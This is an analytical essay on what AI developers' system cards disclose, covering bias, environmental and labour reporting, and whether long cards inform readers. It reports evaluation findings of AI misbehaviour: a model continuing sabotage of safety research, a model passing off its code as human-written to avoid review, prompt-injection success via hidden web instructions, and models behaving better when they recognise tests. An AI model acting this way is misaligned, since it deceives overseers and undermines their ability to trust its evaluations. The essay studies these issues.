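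## How much do system cards say about bias and effects on society?

Most of the outside testers named in system cards, including METR and SecureBio, look for severe risks. Developers publish far less social-impact evaluation, which tests or measures bias, unequal performance, privacy, environmental impact, labour conditions and similar effects. The largest survey, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), scored 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and compared them with 248 later sources, 211 of them produced entirely by outsiders.

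### What developers reported at release

The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven dimensions. A 0 meant no evaluation, a 1 meant a vague mention, a 2 meant a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and a 3 meant enough detail to understand the result in context. For environmental and financial costs, they looked for information about hardware and resources instead of test scores.

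The study gives averages by quarter. The table combines them by year, weighted by the number of models.

| Dimension | 2022 (17 models) | 2023 (38) | 2024 (74) | 2025, to September (47) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Environmental cost | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
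| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Financial cost | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

By 2025, the average score on every dimension was below 1, which means less than a vague mention. Reporting on environmental impact fell furthest. Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies, though part of the overall change could come from different companies releasing models each year. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. The trend on bias is less certain than the trend on energy, because the 11 models from the third quarter of 2025 averaged 1.09 on bias, the highest since early 2023.

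The ranking of companies is almost the reverse of what the length of their recent cards would suggest.

| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.22 | 1.47 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Sensitive content | 1.33 | 1.29 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Unequal performance | 0.67 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| Environmental cost | 0.00 | 0.29 | 1.13 | 2.75 |
| Privacy | 0.11 | 0.47 | 1.27 | 0.50 |
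| Financial cost | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.74 | 1.30 | 1.18 |

Each of these scores is an average across all of a company's models in the study, so thorough reports from years ago still raise Google's and Meta's scores. The scores are a poor guide to what either company discloses now.

In the study, developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average and outsiders' evaluations scored 2.64. The developers' figure presumably includes material they published later, because the quarterly figures for the 186 release reports work out at only 0.56. More importantly, the way the researchers chose outside papers probably widened the gap. They searched for evaluations of each dimension, so a paper on bias was in the sample because it tested for bias, whereas a developer's report could score zero on all seven dimensions.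 Still, outsiders clearly do much of the detailed work on bias, unequal performance and sensitive content.

Outsiders can find out much less about labour. Only 15 of the developers' 186 reports (8%) mentioned the people who label data and moderate content, and there was almost no outside research on them. Outsiders can't learn from a model's answers how many people labelled its data, in which countries they worked, or what they were paid.

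### Why developers leave things out

In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One person at a company said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another called the environment a touchy subject, and said companies report nothing because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". The first interviewee said that companies often run these evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by law.

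Other reasons are technical. One interviewee said there were no real tests for bias because it depends so much on context. A developer can't work out its emissions without knowing where its computing happens, and some computing providers won't disclose even a data centre's postcode. But difficulty can't explain the fall in environmental reporting, because developers managed to report this information in earlier years.

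Ten interviews can't establish how common any of these motives are, and most of the interviewees came from Europe and North America. The scores measure how much detail a developer gave about a test, not the test's quality, so a carefully described but useless test could earn a 3. The study also leaves out effects that depend on how people use a model, such as unemployment and inequality.

### Few shared benchmarks

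Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) looked at the narrower question of whether developers report the same tests. For seven leading models from 2025, it checked which results developers had reported on nine capability benchmarks and nine "responsible AI" benchmarks. Developers reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results and five of the 63 possible responsible AI results. Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5, and two other models had one each.

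The table is better evidence that readers can't compare companies than that the companies don't test. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the companies run internal tests but rarely disclose them in a form that outsiders can compare. The table also omits the CyBench score that xAI reports in its card for Grok 4.1. Only one of the nine benchmarks, BBQ, measures bias between groups of people, and most of the others concern security, misuse or manipulation.

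OpenAI's bias reporting became patchy over the same period. The company used BBQ for GPT-5 in August 2025. Its October technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies content, included a section on fairness and bias (OpenAI, 2025). Stanford's table shows no BBQ result for GPT-5.2, released that December. OpenAI reported a bias test again for GPT-5.6 but not for Astra.

### The balance in current cards

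For Anthropic, the table gives the number of pages from each heading to the next in the Fable 5.1 card. For OpenAI, it mostly gives the number of tests, because the company publishes its cards mainly as web pages.

| Subject | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | 45 pages | 27 of 58 tests |
| Bias between groups of people | 3 pages | No section |
| Political bias and elections | 4 pages | No section |
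| Unequal performance | 2 pages on performance in different languages | No section |
| Privacy | No section | One sentence on training data; some tests of agents |
| Environmental cost | No section | No section |
| Labour | One paragraph | No section |
| Child safety and mental health | 6 pages | Tests for users under 18, self-harm and mental health |

The Anthropic figure for severe risks excludes the 49-page alignment section, which covers everyday misbehaviour as well as dangers that could become catastrophic. Even without that section, Anthropic gave severe risks 15 times as much space as bias between groups, and five times as much as bias between groups, political bias, elections and languages combined.

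In its paragraph on labour, Anthropic says it uses outside platforms to hire people who compare answers and test the model's safety, and that it works only with platforms committed to fair pay and safe workplaces. It doesn't give the number of workers, their countries or their pay, so the paragraph would probably score 1 out of 3 on the scale used by Reuel and colleagues.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* covers only safety and security, with at least 76 pages on severe risks, misalignment and the safeguards against them. Any results on bias would belong in the separate model card. The model card for Gemini 3 Pro was eight pages long, including the benchmarks. *Position* (Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026) cites that card as emphasising safety and review processes, in contrast to documents that report bias scores. Google had the highest bias score of the four companies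 in the table above, which suggests that its older technical reports contributed a lot to its score.

The order of subjects has shifted in the same direction as the page counts. In the Astra card, OpenAI put its Preparedness section after all the tests of everyday behaviour. The outline in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that Preparedness is section 2 of the GPT-6.2 card and everyday behaviour is section 3. Anthropic made a similar change earlier in the year.

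### How the bias tests work

Anthropic measures demographic bias with BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Each question describes two people from different social groups and asks which of them did something. In some questions the text doesn't contain the answer, so the model should say it can't tell, and picking the person who fits the stereotype shows bias. In others the text does give the answer, which may go against the stereotype, and the test measures whether the model still answers correctly. These questions prevent a model from scoring well by always refusing to choose.

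Anthropic's other main test concerns politics. It has 150 topics and nine types of task, such as writing a persuasive argument or a humorous story, which makes 1,350 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair ask for the same thing from opposite political sides. A Claude model then grades the answers in three ways:

- even-handedness, or whether both answers have similar depth and quality;
- opposing perspectives, or whether an answer acknowledges other views;
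- refusals, or whether the model declines to help.

Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness without added instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Anthropic attributes the gain to humorous stories and requests to convince the user of a position.

The first two measures can give very different results. eWeek's *Anthropic* reports the scores from November 2025, when Anthropic first published the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views only 28% of the time. A model can treat both sides equally by writing two equally one-sided essays, which suits a student preparing for a debate better than someone trying to understand the issue. Anthropic's own model graded the responses. It gave Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%) slightly higher scores than Claude for even-handedness, and GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%) lower ones. Claude Opus 4.1 scored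 highest for acknowledging opposing views, at 46%.

It is harder to tell from a bias score how a model behaves in ordinary use. Vladimirova and colleagues, who work at the advertising company Criteo, tested a small Qwen model on descriptions of Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They varied the wording, the random settings and the kind of text they asked for. The model used stereotyped words more than 5% of the time for all four groups when it continued a story, but less than 5% for all four when it wrote a memo for a personnel department. If 5% were the threshold, an auditor who tested only stories would have flagged the model but would have missed the problem by testing only memos.

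They also point out that many audits discard refusals. If a model refuses requests about one religion more often than requests about another, an audit of the answers alone will miss the difference. They propose a "Fairness Card" in which the tester states the prompts, settings, groups, scoring method and treatment of refusals. This resembles the 2019 model card's requirement to report results by group, but with more emphasis on how the tester got them.

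Current cards often don't meet even the older demand. Anthropic, for example, tests harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages, but its table gives only a combined refusal rate. Fable 5.1 refused none of these requests when used without added instructions, so the rate was the same in every language. On claude.ai it refused 0.34%, and readers can't tell whether speakers of Hindi or Arabic met more refusals than speakers of English.

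### What has grown

Developers now report more on child safety, mental health, elections and political bias. None of the study's seven dimensions is devoted to any one of these topics, so the scores could understate what developers have added.

The mental health results are the best example of social testing that readers could act on. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that, without added instructions, the model responded appropriately from start to finish in 60% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, give or take 14 points. On claude.ai, where Anthropic supplies its own instructions, it did so in 94%. The model scored above 99% on single messages with or without the instructions, so that simpler test alone would not have revealed the problem. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes treated self-harm as a way of coping, and the company changed its claude.ai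 instructions before launch. Businesses that build their own services on the model don't get those instructions, and Anthropic encourages them to write similar ones.

Child safety results follow a similar pattern. The model handled 84% of longer conversations appropriately without instructions and 100% on claude.ai. The Fable card has two pages on elections. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower than Opus 5 on election tests, but the difference was within the margin of error.

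OpenAI has expanded its tests for teenagers and mental health but not for elections or political bias. For Astra, it tested whether the model detects that someone may be planning self-harm or violence when this is apparent only from the conversation as a whole. OpenAI then added MentalHealthBench in its October update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

Political pressure may help explain which kinds of bias get attention. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised Claude's neutrality while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". Two months earlier, the interviewee at a developer that may have been Anthropic had cited the political climate as a reason to downplay bias. This climate could have encouraged companies to test whether models treat political views fairly and discouraged them from discussing whether models treat groups of people fairly.

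### The argument over priorities

One reason to give severe risks most of the space is the size of the possible harm. A small chance of helping someone cause a pandemic could matter more than a common but mild stereotype. Outsiders can also test a released model for bias, and companies can correct what they find, but a test for weapons risk is most useful before anyone has access. That test may also need a version without safeguards, which only the developer can provide. Some of the danger comes before release. OpenAI says its framework required safeguards for Astra inside the company because of the model's hacking ability and its capacity to act alone.

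The risks have also become less hypothetical, so it is unsurprising that the cards give them more space. In November 2026, after Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI released at the High level for self-improvement.

People who want system cards to say more about social effects can reply that a model's biases affect users now, in hiring, medicine and other ordinary work, and that researchers can already measure many of them. Conclusions about severe risks often depend on judgement and on tests that cover only part of a dangerous task. If developers publish that evidence despite its flaws, the flaws in bias tests aren't a good reason to publish nothing. Leaving bias testing to outsiders also has drawbacks. Outsiders usually start after release, and Reuel and colleagues found that they concentrate on popular models from the United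 States and China, so less prominent models get little scrutiny from anyone.

The division of labour fails completely for energy, data work and the sources of training data, because outsiders can't measure them without the developer's help. For these subjects, I think the case for disclosure is stronger than the case against, however one ranks the risk of a pandemic against the harm of stereotypes. A figure for electricity use takes one line, and the number, location and pay of data workers would fit in a short table. Meta's card for Llama 4 includes an emissions estimate.

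Bias tests take more work, but a developer that already has one can easily run it again. OpenAI's bias test had filled less than a page, so dropping it saved almost no space.

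## Does a longer system card tell readers more?

A developer can easily add another page of results, but readers may learn less from several hundred such pages than from a short, well-organised document. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a good test case because it is 319 pages long and researchers in Norway have analysed how Anthropic presents the results in it.

### What the extra pages add

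A card with many specific claims gives outsiders more to check. The day after Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card, it removed a quotation it had attributed to that model, because the older Opus 4.6 had written it. It also corrected its account of what Eleos AI Research had found. A card without quotations or named outsiders would have contained neither mistake, but readers would have learned less from it.

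A longer card also gives the developer room to admit more problems. Five pages of Anthropic's Fable 5 card describe mistakes that Claude made at work, including an attempt to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. These examples partly serve the company's interest, since it uses them as evidence that the model can't yet replace its researchers.

A finding by the UK AI Security Institute is harder to use that way. The institute tested whether Mythos 5 would sabotage research on AI safety, and the model never started any itself. In a second test, the institute gave the model a record of a task in which it had supposedly already begun sabotage. Mythos 5 actively continued in 14% of these cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8. The institute was unsure what this meant for ordinary use, because a model may never encounter such a situation, but it warned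 that small misaligned actions could escalate into larger ones. In its launch post, Anthropic described the model's misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, while the 14% figure appears on page 130 of the card.

A longer card can also make it easier to compare models over time. Anthropic often changes its tests and graders, but a long card has room to report new scores for older models under the new conditions. For the Fable 5 card, Anthropic used the same 61 malicious programming requests as for Opus 4.8, with a newer model as the grader. Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of them, Mythos Preview 95.41% and Sonnet 4.6 76.60%. A reader who took the older models' scores from their own cards would be comparing results from two different graders.

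### Setbacks beneath a reassuring summary

Few people will read as far as page 130. A system card of average length takes about two hours to read at 250 words a minute, and this one is far longer. Even a LessWrong reviewer who regularly covers these cards admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* to skipping parts of it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for volunteering alarming facts in its August report, but adds that this means another 186 pages to read every so often.

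Most readers therefore depend on the executive summary. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, argues that the card makes the model look better than the evidence does. Michael Riegler and five colleagues compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed how transparent and verifiable the reporting was, but did not test the models. They say Anthropic reports three safety setbacks "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

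| Setback | Executive summary | Body of the card |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing sabotage of safety research | No mention; alignment "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8 | 14% of cases, up from 2% for Mythos Preview |
| Hidden instructions on web pages | "Broadly comparable" to earlier models; best result yet on an outside benchmark | Without safeguards, 29.7% of attacks succeeded, up from 5.9% for Mythos Preview; with safeguards, 6.5%, up from 2.0% |
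| Conversations about suicide and self-harm | "Some regressions", largely dealt with by claude.ai's instructions | 54% of longer conversations handled appropriately, down from 70% for Mythos Preview |

The criticism fits the sabotage result best. Anthropic mentions the behaviour in general terms in a list of key findings on page 100, where it says it does not find this "fully novel or actively dangerous", but it does not mention or allude to the behaviour in the executive summary. The criticism is also fair for web pages, where Anthropic describes a fivefold increase over Mythos Preview as "broadly comparable", although Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 without safeguards. Anthropic then developed new safeguards that stopped every attack in the test. Because it developed them after seeing these results, testing them on new attacks would give better evidence.

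The criticism is weak on self-harm, because Anthropic admits the setback in the summary and the two scores' margins of error overlap. With claude.ai's instructions, Fable 5 handled 96% of the longer conversations appropriately, compared with 85% for Opus 4.8.

Simula's summary of its analysis has a similar fault. It describes Mythos 5 as about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, without saying that this applies only when sabotage has already begun. Anyone summarizing 319 pages has to omit some conditions, but omitting this one changes what the figure means.

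Simula also criticised two choices that it considered specific to Anthropic. The company had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data (data that contains test questions or answers), and it had added a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. The safeguard was meant to avoid helping other developers build frontier language models, and Anthropic described it in the first version of the card. Two days later, the company announced a replacement that sends such requests to a weaker Opus model and notifies people who use Anthropic's apps. It also rewrote the description, and the card now explains what the old safeguard did only on page 250, in the section on model welfare. That section says early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. Anthropic does not appear to have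 replied publicly to Simula's analysis.

Riegler and colleagues found safety setbacks comparable to Anthropic's in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and similar limits on transparency and reproducibility in the OpenAI and Google cards they reviewed. They don't treat Anthropic as unusually bad, and Anthropic gave more information than either company about contamination and about how its model compares with competitors' models. This is mild evidence in favour of long cards. But critics will also find more to object to in a long card, because they can't accuse a developer of burying a setback that it never published.

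### Comparing and repeating the results

Two system cards can both be long and full of tables yet have few results that a reader can compare. Campsie and colleagues give three reasons: developers write their own tests, they run shared tests under different settings, and models already score near the maximum on many familiar tests. Anthropic plans to drop one test that has become too easy, GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions on which Mythos 5 scored 94.1%. But it still reports another, an outside prompt-injection benchmark on which a single attack succeeds 0.1% of the time against each of Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, because it has found no good replacement that allows fair comparisons between developers.

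Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a good example of the difference that settings make. For its 89 command-line tasks, a model needs a harness, which is software that passes its commands to the computer and returns the output, and developers use different ones. The Fable 5 card contains these results:

| Model | Harness | Who ran it | Score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5 | mini-SWE-agent | Anthropic | 88.0% |
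| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | Anthropic | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | Harbor, which maintains the leaderboard | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | Anthropic | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's Codex | Not stated | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google's Gemini CLI | Not stated | 70.7% |

Opus 4.8 scores higher than GPT-5.5 if Harbor's figure is used, but lower if either of the other two is used. A score of 82.7% over 445 trials also has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so these results don't establish which model is better. Gemini scores 12 points lower than Opus 4.8, but without a Gemini result on the shared harness, readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from the model. Fable 5's score of 84.3% partly reflects Opus 4.8, because a safeguard handed the rest of the task to that model in 20.9% of trials.

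Developers can also score the same test differently. In GraphWalks, which OpenAI published in 2025, the model reads a long list of linked points and has to find, for example, every point that links to a given one. The score is

F1 = 2 × correct points named / (points named + points in the right answer)

For some questions, the right answer contains no points. A model that correctly names none gets 0 under the published rule, but Anthropic gives it 1. If a tenth of the questions were like this, a perfect model would score 90% under the published rule and 100% under Anthropic's. On one version of the test, Anthropic lists Mythos 5 at 99.96% beside OpenAI's own figure of 90.1% for GPT-5.5. If OpenAI used the published rule, the difference in scoring could explain some or nearly all of that gap. Readers can't tell how much without knowing how many questions have empty answers, and Anthropic refers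 them to the Opus 4.6 card for details.

Outsiders often can't repeat a result either. The longest GraphWalks problems exceed the limit of Anthropic's public service, and only selected partners can use Mythos 5. Simula found that some of the card's headline results depended on internal software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use.

The problem extends well beyond system cards. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the published results they gathered lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length. Where a developer and an outsider reported the same test, these details appeared in 16.6% of the outsiders' records and none of the developers'. When several organisations reported a score, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The study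 may miss settings that developers describe in prose. For instance, Anthropic states in the Fable 5 card that Mythos 5's scores are averages of five trials at maximum effort unless otherwise specified. The study also isn't wholly independent of Simula's analysis, because Riegler is one of its many authors.

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), Vishwarupe, Flechais and two other Oxford computer scientists argue that results are hardest to repeat where they matter most. For an ordinary image-recognition test, outsiders can usually get the code, the model and the questions. For a claim that a model gives no dangerous help with weapons, they get a written account without the test procedure. The researchers use Mythos Preview as an example because Anthropic disclosed so much about it. Anthropic published a long card and a risk assessment,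 and outsiders published evaluations, but outsiders still can't repeat the tests behind the main safety claims.

The paper proposes three levels of disclosure. Researchers would publish their test materials if that was safe, and otherwise show them to reviewers in confidence. If that was also too dangerous, they could describe the test but could not use it to argue that a model was below a threshold or ready for release. The proposal applies to papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so it wouldn't bind the writers of system cards. They could adopt the last rule anyway, since it limits what they can claim without requiring them to disclose more.

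### When the model recognises the test

A test that anyone can repeat may still mislead if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Let r be the share of test runs in which it does so, m₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and m₀ its rate in the others. The testers then measure

r × m₁ + (1 − r) × m₀

whereas users encounter something closer to m₀. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. The testers would measure 1%. With 2,900 runs, about the number of investigations in Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5, the margin of error would be roughly 0.4 points. The developer would then publish a precise figure that was five times too low, and further runs would make it more precise without bringing it any closer to 5%.

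Anthropic devotes 14 pages of the Fable 5 card to the problem of the model recognising that it is being tested. The company looked for patterns in the model's internal activity that are linked to being tested, used a second tool to put that activity into words, and asked the model afterwards how likely it was that a session had been a test. The company found high rates of recognition with all three methods, but the methods agreed only weakly about which sessions the model had recognised. Scenarios based on real work at Anthropic aroused the least suspicion.

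A model's unprompted comments are a poor guide to whether it can recognize a test. In the UK institute's main sabotage test, Mythos 5 never mentioned that it might be in a test. But when the institute asked it to tell real records from artificial copies, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Anthropic also tried to find out whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. In 200 scenarios, it suppressed three internal patterns linked to being tested, one at a time. Suppressing one made the model mention tests less and misbehave more, for example by accepting claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. Suppressing the other two had smaller and less consistent effects. Suppressing unrelated patterns sometimes changed misbehaviour by a similar amount, so the experiment suggests that the safety scores are somewhat too good but doesn't establish by how much.

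Anthropic remains fairly confident in its assessment, partly because earlier Claude models behaved in use much as its tests had led it to expect. That argument is good for everyday work but weaker for rare, high-stakes situations, for which the company acknowledges it has no reliable source of comparable real records. These 14 pages are useful because readers learn from them which scores to distrust, but the explanation cannot correct those scores.

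### A short update and a long card

Samadi writes that "length can create its own opacity" and that a comprehensive report can make readers confident before they have understood its limits. Samadi's standard for a good document is that an outsider can follow the steps from a test result to a risk, a safeguard and a decision to release. Two documents from the summer of 2026 suggest that page count is a poor guide to whether a document meets this standard.

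OpenAI's August update to the GPT-5.6 card is much shorter than the July card and has no section on alignment, but it is sufficient for its purpose. It covers only the ChatGPT versions, which have less opportunity to act on their own than models in coding and work products. It also gives the new Sol's lower score on self-harm and OpenAI's reason for releasing the model anyway, so readers can judge whether they agree with the decision.

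The Fable 5 card is less satisfactory on one of the most serious risks it covers. Anthropic devotes about 16 pages to chemical and biological tests. In one test, six teams, each with a biologist and an AI specialist, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease expert beat all three teams that had one. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 does not reach CB-2, the threshold for help with new weapons, but says this judgement is much less clear than for earlier models.

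Anthropic then acknowledges that a highly sophisticated state attacker could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model. But it rates the risk of catastrophe from new weapons as low, though higher than for any previous model. Only one sentence connects the admission to the rating: Anthropic does not currently believe that such attackers are prioritising an attempt, or that access is easier than for other models on the market. It gives no evidence there for either belief and leaves the fuller discussion to a "forthcoming Risk Report". The next risk report came out in August, two months after Fable 5's release. A page explaining why Anthropic doesn't believe states are prioritising such an attempt would have been more useful for judging this risk than any of the card's 56 pages of benchmarks.
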